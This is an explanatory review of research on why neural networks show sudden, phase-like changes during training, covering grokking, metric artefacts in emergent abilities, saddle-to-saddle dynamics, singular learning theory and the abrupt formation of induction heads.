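# Causes of Sudden, Phase-Like Changes Inside Neural Networks

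## What counts as a sudden change inside a network

A phase-like change in a neural network is a qualitative change in its internal computation or behaviour that happens within a small part of training, or within a narrow range of some setting such as the network's size. Training is a steady process of many thousands of small corrections, so it is not obvious why a network should change suddenly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out a practical problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks. If a capability can appear after a little extra training, a developer can learn little about the finished model by testing a half-trained one.

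### Weights, loss and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples called the training set. The network makes a prediction for each example, and a formula called the loss expresses the prediction's error as a single number. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

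Gradient descent lowers the loss. At every step it computes the gradient, which states how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a short distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Many training runs add weight decay, a rule that also shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights.

A network can reach a low loss on its training set by memorising the examples rather than learning a rule. Researchers therefore test it on a held-out set, which contains examples the network never trains on.

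Most language models are transformers, networks built around components called attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes how much attention to give each earlier position and passes on information from the positions that receive high attention. A circuit is a group of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. It may involve several heads in different layers. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the usual test of whether a component belongs to a circuit. The researcher runs the network on an input it handles correctly, saves the component's activity, and inserts it into a run on an input the network gets wrong. If the network then answers correctly, the component plays a causal part. A weaker method is to train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to read some property off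 the network's activity. Kendiukhov notes that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

Both methods work on a finished network and on a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights saved partway through training. Researchers can apply them to a series of checkpoints to find out when a circuit formed.

### Score, loss and internal computation

A report of "sudden learning" may refer to a change in a test score, in the loss or in the network's internal computation. The loss is more sensitive than a score such as the share of questions answered correctly, because it reflects small gains in the probability of the right answer even while the network still answers wrongly. Neither shows how the network computes its answers, so identifying a change in the computation requires measuring the network's weights and activity.

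A network's loss, its score on a particular task and its internal circuits can change at different rates. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), recounts a well-known case in which language models of 6, 13 and 175 billion weights solved 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions, although the general test loss falls smoothly with size. No model filled the wide gap between 13 and 175 billion, so some of the abruptness may come from the choice of sizes. The survey also cites a study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well on average but differed dramatically on downstream tasks. In grokking, a network abruptly begins to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples, but the circuit responsible grows gradually while the score on unseen examples hardly moves.

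A plateau is a stretch of training in which a measured quantity hardly moves. Grokking shows that a network can keep changing internally while its score is on a plateau. Researchers track such changes with a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that shows a circuit forming before the network's behaviour does. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers usually develop these measures. They work out the finished circuit at the end of training, design a number that expresses how complete it is, and compute that number on earlier checkpoints. This can show convincingly that a visible jump was built up gradually, but a measure designed after the outcome was known has not yet predicted anything. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way.

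### Phase transitions, strict and loose

Researchers often call these events phase transitions, a term from physics with a stricter meaning than most of them intend. Take iron losing its magnetism as it heats up. The control parameter is the quantity the experimenter varies, here temperature. The order parameter is a measured property that distinguishes the phases, here the magnetisation, which is zero above a critical temperature and grows from zero below it. Strictly speaking, the curve has a break only in an infinitely large system. Any finite sample gives a smooth curve, and the sign of a transition is that the curve sharpens as the sample grows. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, carries the idea over to networks. Near the critical point, and leaving out a correction that fades with size, a network's measured ability A should follow

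A ≈ F((λ − λc) × s^(1/ν))

where λ is the control parameter, λc its critical value, s the size of the system, ν a constant and F one smooth curve shared by all sizes. The width of the transition then shrinks as s^(−1/ν). With ν = 1, doubling the size halves the width. A curve that stays equally steep at every size is a smooth crossover, however dramatic it looks in a plot.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that a steep training curve from one network doesn't establish a phase transition in the strict sense. The paper borrows a sequence of checks from statistical physics. The researcher first chooses a size variable and an order parameter, then plots the Binder cumulant, a statistic of the order parameter's fluctuations, against the control parameter for each size and tests whether the curves all cross at one point. The next check is whether the peaks in those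 fluctuations keep growing with size as a power law or level off. Only then does the researcher ask what type of transition it is. For grokking, the checks give strong evidence against a smooth crossover, but the paper leaves the type of transition open.

It is less clear what counts as size in a network than in a lump of iron. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies arithmetic that wraps around at a number p, as hours wrap around at twelve, and uses p, rather than the number of neurons, as the size of the system. It analyzes 350 training runs to compare how the transition narrows as p grows. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) varies the width of the network instead. Each paper may be right about its own setting, but the strict claim holds only relative to the chosen size variable. All three papers also concern grokking, which researchers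 have seen almost exclusively in small, closed tasks.

Nobody has run such checks for most events of interest to people who train networks. Barez and colleagues therefore use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representation, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and internals shift together. From here on, "phase-like change" has the same loose sense and implies nothing about critical points or infinite systems.

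### The objection that the metric makes the jump

The best-known challenge to sudden change came out of a debate about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, the score is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

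| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | about 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | about 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | about 82% |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the score rises more than sevenfold. A model with a lower accuracy of 0.50 per token gets about one answer in a thousand wholly right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred questions and the ability will seem absent. The same arithmetic applies if the rows are successive checkpoints of one network instead of models of different sizes, so the objection also matters for changes during training. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is a simplification. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are wholly right than p^L predicts and the score rises more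 gradually.

They tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct the answer, improvement was smooth. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced a jump in image networks by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

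The paper explicitly does not rule out real jumps. Its preferred metric, token edit distance, does not measure the size of a numerical error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 is off by 7000 but has only one token wrong. Edit distance can therefore change smoothly even if the model's ability to add changes suddenly.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

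Sometimes the jump remains under a graded measure, contrary to what the objection predicts. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and scored them on two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability they gave to the correct option. The jumps remained. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much the model learned from them, both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose. These transitions appeared in the loss on held-out data, which has no threshold that could have created them. By contrast, Sun and Wang compared thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition in any. But their curves pool models with different designs and training data, which can smooth out abrupt changes that occur at different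 points in different models.

Work on random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its data, shows most clearly how pooling does this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that succeeded on the longer sums and those that failed. The clusters remained separate under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually as the networks grew, though success first became possible abruptly, at a minimum depth or width. They found the same split in a language model of half a billion weights after re-randomising its top layer and retraining it from 80 seeds. The difference between networks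 with and without the skill is therefore real, but a jump in a curve drawn from one run per size may be partly luck, because neighbouring points may come from different clusters.

A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes within a single run. If a network learns many skills, each quickly but at a different time, the average loss over all examples declines gently. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for undoing this averaging. It first selects the directions in weight space where the loss has the strongest curvature, adding new ones at successive checkpoints and dropping those that bring no overall improvement. For each example and direction, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction by multiplying the gradient's component in that direction by the distance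 moved and adding a correction for curvature. The running total of these estimates over training gives one curve per example per direction. POLCA then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

The main test used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers, where some digits need a carry from the column before. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves did not isolate carrying, since only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. The average loss had levelled off by about step 1,000, but 35.5% of the POLCA groups had their sharpest change after that point, compared with none of the ordinary loss-curve groups. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the POLCA groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or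 "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The figures for carrying describe the best group, not a typical one, and both models are tiny by current standards. The total loss on an example is a sum over many directions, so it may stay smooth even when the loss along one direction drops sharply, as often happened here. POLCA is therefore good evidence that learning proceeds in steps beneath a smooth average, but weaker evidence that behaviour changes in steps.

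Measurements on circuits avoid the scoring problem, since the choice of test metric cannot create or remove an attention head. Barez and colleagues report that heads can take on specialised roles within short stretches of training. The standard example is induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose position Berti and colleagues adopt, go further and hold that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent without an internal mechanism that explains it. That standard of proof seems right, but it is demanding. Barez and colleagues consider it still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a genuine change of mechanism.

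### Three causes and a false alarm

Shortcut learning can produce a phase-like change when a network starts or stops relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Grokking produces one when a general rule replaces memorised answers late in training. Preference imitation trains a model to reproduce the choices or tastes of raters, a reward model or another model. It can produce a phase-like change when optimisation pushes the model towards responses that the preference data hardly covered. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can make a score jump even though the network has learned no new rule.

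## Why steady training can produce long plateaus and fast jumps

Gradient descent follows the same rule at every step, yet the loss can stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then fall quickly. The simplest network that does this has two weights, and a short calculation gives its entire training run.

### A network with two weights

The network multiplies its input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its output is y = abx. The correct output is sx, where the number s measures the strength of the relationship between input and target. If the inputs have an average square of one, the loss is

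loss = ½(s − ab)²

Gradient flow is an idealisation of training in which the steps are so small that the weights move continuously. Let time t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Then the weight a changes at the rate b(s − ab), and the weight b changes at the rate a(s − ab). Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so both hardly move when they are near zero.

If both weights start at the same small positive value, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

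du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation. From a starting value u₀, the product follows an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

and it reaches a given value u at time

t = (1/(2s)) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The formula gives these times:

| Strength s | Starting value u₀ | Time to reach half of s | Time from 10% to 90% of s |
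|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 11.0 | 8.8 |

Making the starting value a thousand times smaller doubles the wait but leaves the rise unchanged, because u at first grows by a constant factor per unit of time. Growing from 0.000001 to 0.001 takes 3.45 units of time, or 3,450 steps with a step size of 0.001, during which the loss falls by only about 0.2%. The network changes steadily throughout the plateau, but the change is too small to show in the loss. The longer wait also makes the same rise look more abrupt on a plot of the whole run. With the larger start, the rise takes about half the time needed to reach 90% of the target, and with the smaller start it takes about a quarter.

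A network with a single weight w has no such plateau. Its weight changes at the rate s − w, which is highest at the start, and covers half the distance to the target s in 0.69 units of time. The plateau comes from multiplying small weights together, which every network with more than one layer does.

### Learning one component after another

Saxe and colleagues extended the calculation to linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has its own strength s. Each mode obeys the two-weight equation independently of the others if the input features are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the starting weights line up with the modes.

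The network therefore learns strong modes first. In a network with two modes, of strengths 1 and 0.25, that both start at 0.001, the strong mode is 90% learned at t ≈ 4.6, and the weak one does not reach 10% until t ≈ 6.6. The loss starts at about 0.53 and stays close to 0.03 between those two times. Learning the weak mode then removes the remaining loss, but its rise takes four times as long as the strong mode's.

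Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, even though their weights did not line up with the modes at the start. A network with tanh units, whose output levels off at a maximum and a minimum, also followed them reasonably well, but the researchers warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

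*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures what a single training example contributes at each stage of learning in a network of this kind. The network learned which features belong to which living things, separating animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early in training, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, the same example made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the pattern. The researchers also removed examples for short periods only, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the peak in measured influence. The stages determine what the network can learn from an example, as well as the shape of the loss curve.

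### From one saddle point to the next

In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at a = b = 0. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss, but moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point. The gradient is tiny near a saddle point, so training that starts close to one stays there for a while. In a linear network with several modes, the state in which the network has learned only the strongest few is another saddle point. Training moves from one saddle point to the next and plateaus near each, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

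Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out the timing for networks with two layers. If ρ is the scale of the starting weights, the wait near each saddle is of the order of log(1/ρ), while the time to move to the next saddle does not grow as ρ shrinks. A mode of strength s emerges at about t = log(1/ρ)/(2s), which has the same form as the two-weight result. They also found that the directions of the weights line up with the modes of the data during the first wait, while the weights are still tiny and the loss is still at its initial value. A progress measure based on direction would therefore show learning well before the loss did. The proof requires uncorrelated inputs and a special start with one layer at zero, but the researchers expect the early alignment to survive correlated inputs.

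A linear network can only learn linear rules. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theory to other designs by counting units, which may be neurons, image filters or attention heads. The paper first proves that any point where a narrow network stops learning also exists inside a wider one, for instance with the extra unit's weights at zero. In the wider network, that point is typically a saddle. The paper then shows that the wide network can leave the saddle along paths on which it still acts like a narrow one. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. If some directions or units grow much faster than the rest, training stays close to such a path, and each jump brings one or a few new units into use.

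In linear networks, units grow at different rates because some modes in the data are stronger than others. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the step that turns attention scores into proportions, the difference comes from the starting weights. A unit of size v grows roughly as dv/dt = v², which magnifies small leads. A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when one that started at 0.008 has reached only 0.038.

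The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues gave all modes the same strength, the linear network kept only its first plateau, while the attention layer also kept later ones, though they were shorter.

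Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, and large random ones generally eliminate this stepwise learning. Networks of tanh units probably do not show it in general either. The analysis of training dynamics covers only two-layer networks, although simulations of several deeper networks showed the same pattern. For full transformers, it is not even clear which layers would take on new units at each jump.

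### The first escape in deep networks

Depth can make the wait far more sensitive to the starting weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at normal size. The time until the network leaves its first saddle depends on ε as follows:

| Layers that start small | Growth of the wait | Effect of reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 |
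|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not depend on ε | none |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 1.5 times as long |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 times as long |

The total number of layers changes the escape time only by a constant factor. The result holds for tanh and other smooth units. To test it, Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant factor at one starting scale for each r from 1 to 6, then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched simulated training.

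Their theory also implies that one drop in the loss may reflect several features. If the network has a single output, several features of the target leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the data and the target set in advance. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) covers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. It proves that the best direction of escape concentrates on few patterns in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the strongest pattern is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16.

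Rawal and DeWeese assume that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs. Without one, the network lacks an easy first step. Suppose each input is 1 or −1 at random. The target x₁x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with every single input and every product of two inputs, so the network has to learn all three inputs at once. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ uses the same inputs but lets the network learn x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), define the leap of a target as roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must learn together. The leap is 3 for the first target and 1 for the second. They conjecture that with d inputs the training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is less than 2. For 100 inputs, this factor is a million for the first target and 10,000 for the second. They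 proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks under restrictive assumptions, and in that setting training also moves from saddle to saddle.

These results cover only shallow networks or a deep network's first escape from a saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics over all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Researchers have therefore proven that this mechanism can produce plateaus and jumps in these settings, but not that it causes the ones seen in large language models.

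### Competition between simple and complex solutions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, explains jumps by the complexity of competing solutions. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of moving a single setting step by step. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability, the one it had before any data, multiplied by e^(−n × loss). Adding up these products over a region of settings and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy F. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. For the region around a solution with loss L,

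F ≈ nL + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. To find λ, consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of L. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. After n examples, only settings within about 1/n of the best loss keep much probability. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is the term λ log n.

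The two-weight network shows how λ differs from a count of weights. Every pair with ab = s is a perfect solution, so the solutions form a curve. The pairs with a loss below ε form a strip around this curve with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If only one pair were perfect and the loss rose with the square of the distance from it, the low-loss pairs would fill a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A solution counts as simpler if many changes to its weights barely change the loss. Lee and colleagues explain that this freedom allows abrupt change. In a classical statistical model with one best setting, the probability narrows smoothly around that setting as data accumulate, whereas in a neural network it can jump from one region to another.

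Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's and its λ is 5 higher. The complex solution gains 0.01n from its better fit but incurs a penalty of 5 log n for its complexity. The gain and the penalty are equal when n/log n = 5/0.01 = 500, at n ≈ 4,170.

| Examples n | Gain from fit, 0.01n | Cost of complexity, 5 log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | about 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
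| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | about 330 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | about 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

Neither solution changes as the data grow, but the odds between them depend exponentially on the difference in their free energies, so the odds reverse within a narrow range of n. The formula omits constant terms, including the effect of the prior. A constant of 5 in favour of the simple solution would move the switch to about 4,730 examples.

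### The weak link between Bayesian learning and training

The calculation describes how a Bayesian learner's preference changes with the amount of data, but a training run updates one set of weights over time, often on a fixed set of examples. Applying the theory to training therefore requires assuming that the two processes pass through similar stages.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to its steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which these noisy steps eventually sample weights from a version of the Bayesian distribution. The steps and batches must be small, and the noise must vary slowly across weight space and be equally strong in all directions. But this result describes where training on a fixed amount of data settles in the long run, and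 a jump halfway through training happens before then. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) likewise distinguishes Bayesian updating from the local search on a fixed sample that people use in practice.

Training can also get stuck where a Bayesian learner cannot. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory of how attention heads learn to copy with networks trained by Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The theory matches the trained networks only after the researchers discard runs that got stuck in poor solutions. Noise can carry a run over the barrier between two solutions, but the time this takes depends on the barrier, which the free energy formula does not include.

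In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen and colleagues hypothesize that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart. They trained small networks to compress six features into two hidden units. Every jump they observed led to a lower loss and a higher λ, the combination for which the formula predicts a switch if one ignores the constant terms. This supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to, because the same pattern could appear without any Bayesian competition. A network that brings one more unit into use at each saddle would also be expected to become more accurate and more complex.

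The two explanations differ on the role of the starting weights. In the two-weight network, smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau even when the data and the target stay the same. Since n does not grow, at least some plateaus can occur without a switch between Bayesian solutions. The formula also compares local minima, where no small move lowers the loss, whereas on a plateau near a saddle some small moves still lower it.

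### A test in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives a free energy formula for this setting, with regret in place of the loss. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could achieve. The formula suggests that training should move from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret, and that λ should rise at each jump.

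The researchers trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent typically went through three phases. First it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and dropped quickly between them.

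To estimate λ at a checkpoint, they took noisy gradient steps from it while a penalty held the weights nearby, and measured how much the regret rose on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings work almost as well, which gives a low λ. Across 25 networks with different random seeds, the estimates were:

| Phase | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
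| To the top-left corner | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The increases are large compared with the spread, and the estimates could have come out flat or falling, so the experiment was a real test of the prediction. In the second half of the last phase, λ declined slowly while the agent's behaviour hardly changed, an example of internal change during a plateau in performance. Elliott and colleagues interpret the decline as the network settling into a simpler version of the same solution.

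The sequence of phases depended on the training settings. The discount rate determines how much a delayed reward is worth to the agent, and the main experiment used 0.98. When the rate was 0.99 and the cheese was in a random position in 60% or 70% of episodes, the agent skipped the corner phase. The researchers chose the settings for the λ measurements because they produced two jumps in the largest share of runs, so the results do not show how common such jumps are. The theory also does not predict the training step at which a jump occurs. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between their Bayesian learner and gradient descent an open challenge. The experiment supports λ as a measure of complexity that tracks these stages, but does not establish that Bayesian competition causes them.

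### How many jumps add up to a smooth loss

The POLCA results suggested that abrupt gains in separate skills can average out to a smooth loss curve in a small transformer. The quantisation model of scaling, which Zhao places among the solvable models of emergence, applies the same idea to large networks. It treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some skills matter for many examples and others for very few, and the network learns the most widely used first.

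Suppose the k-th skill accounts for a share of the initial loss proportional to 1/k². After the network learns ten skills, 5.8% of that loss remains, and after a hundred, 0.6%. The 11th skill removes about 9% of the remaining loss, which might be visible as a small step, but the 101st removes only 1%. After K skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/K. If the wait for a skill is inversely proportional to how often examples need it, the k-th skill arrives at a time proportional to k². The plotted loss then falls in a smooth curve, proportional to one over the square root of training time, so training four times as long halves it.

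This model is built on the assumption that each skill arrives all at once, so its fit to a smooth loss curve is not evidence for that assumption. Martin and colleagues derived a similar smoothing for linear networks from the equations of training. With 24 input dimensions and very small starting weights, the loss fell in visible steps, one for each mode. As the number of dimensions grows, the modes' strengths get closer together and the steps merge into a continuous decline. Each mode still has a plateau followed by a rise, but these are visible only when that mode is measured separately.

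## Attention circuits that form abruptly in language models

The formation of induction heads changes so many of a language model's predictions at once that the average loss curve visibly bends. Most other abrupt gains do not show up in the average loss. Researchers have also tested what causes induction heads to form by altering networks before and during training.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

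Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B and the model has to predict the next one. Two attention heads in different layers can work out that C should follow:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C now also carries the information that B came before it.
2. At the second B, the induction head in a later layer searches for positions that carry the information "B came before". It finds the position of C and attends to it.
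3. The induction head copies C to the output, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

Induction heads work on any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in the training data, so they don't depend on stored phrases. In a standard transformer, the mechanism needs at least two layers because the second head searches the first head's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens that repeats. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

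### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Their score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew to about 0.4, where it stayed. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The score is a difference between two losses, so the jump could not have come from a pass/fail threshold in the metric.

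Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models came in the first 1–2% of training. The loss curve has a small bump there, where the loss falls faster than just before or after. One-layer transformers showed none of these changes. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake an induction head would make because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

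Matching dates are weak evidence of cause, especially for the large models, for which the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints. The network might, for example, learn a general way to pass information between layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In an attention head, each position has a key, a list of numbers that determines which searches will find it. In the altered "smeared key" design, each head can blend the keys of neighbouring positions:

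key used at position j = m × (key of j) + (1 − m) × (key of j − 1)

The network learns a value of m between 0 and 1 for each head. A single head can then find the token that came after B without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer transformers acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the difficulty of combining two heads had been delaying the transition.

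In a second intervention, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models. In small transformers made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly timing. The circuit may also change later. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads turned into heads that represent the task shown by a prompt's examples.

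### Smooth components that multiply

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined the circuit's parts as it formed. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image matching one of the first two. The task was to give the matching label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not learn a fixed label for each character. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time because the network had learned to choose between the two labels present but not to match the images. Accuracy then rose to 99.99%, and the network also succeeded on characters it had never seen.

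Clamping supplies part of a circuit's finished computation from the first training step and lets the network learn the rest. If the remaining part still shows a plateau and a jump, it must contain further components that depend on each other.

| Supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop in the loss over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Plateau and a similar drop |
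| The whole first-layer computation | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Almost smooth |
| Everything except copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three components, which carry the previous token forward, find the match and copy the label. The network learns each one smoothly when the others are in place. When it has to learn all three together, each is useful only to the extent that the others work, as with the two weights whose product determined the output. If the components' strengths multiply, the circuit works at 0.8% of full strength when each component is at 20%, and at 51% when each is at 80%.

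The decomposition also explained the timing of the jump. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump in the full network.

The second layer had eight heads, and many became induction heads whose contributions added up. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, since the others could together compensate. Networks with only one active head in the second layer also improved abruptly, but somewhat later. Adding up heads therefore speeds up learning, while the abruptness comes from the multiplication inside each circuit. Barez and colleagues instead summarise the experiment as many heads developing gradually while their combined effect jumps.

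### Sparse attention and repetition

An induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out why such sparse attention tends to form abruptly. In their simplest task, a sequence has T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer depends only on the last token. The model has to learn where to attend and how to turn that token into the answer. Let w measure its progress on the second problem, and let a be the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they obey

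dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

At first w is zero, so a does not change. The weight w grows slowly because the relevant token gets only 1/T of the attention. As w grows, attending to the relevant token begins to reduce the loss, and the extra attention makes w grow faster. In simulations, the plateau's length was almost exactly proportional to T and to √d.

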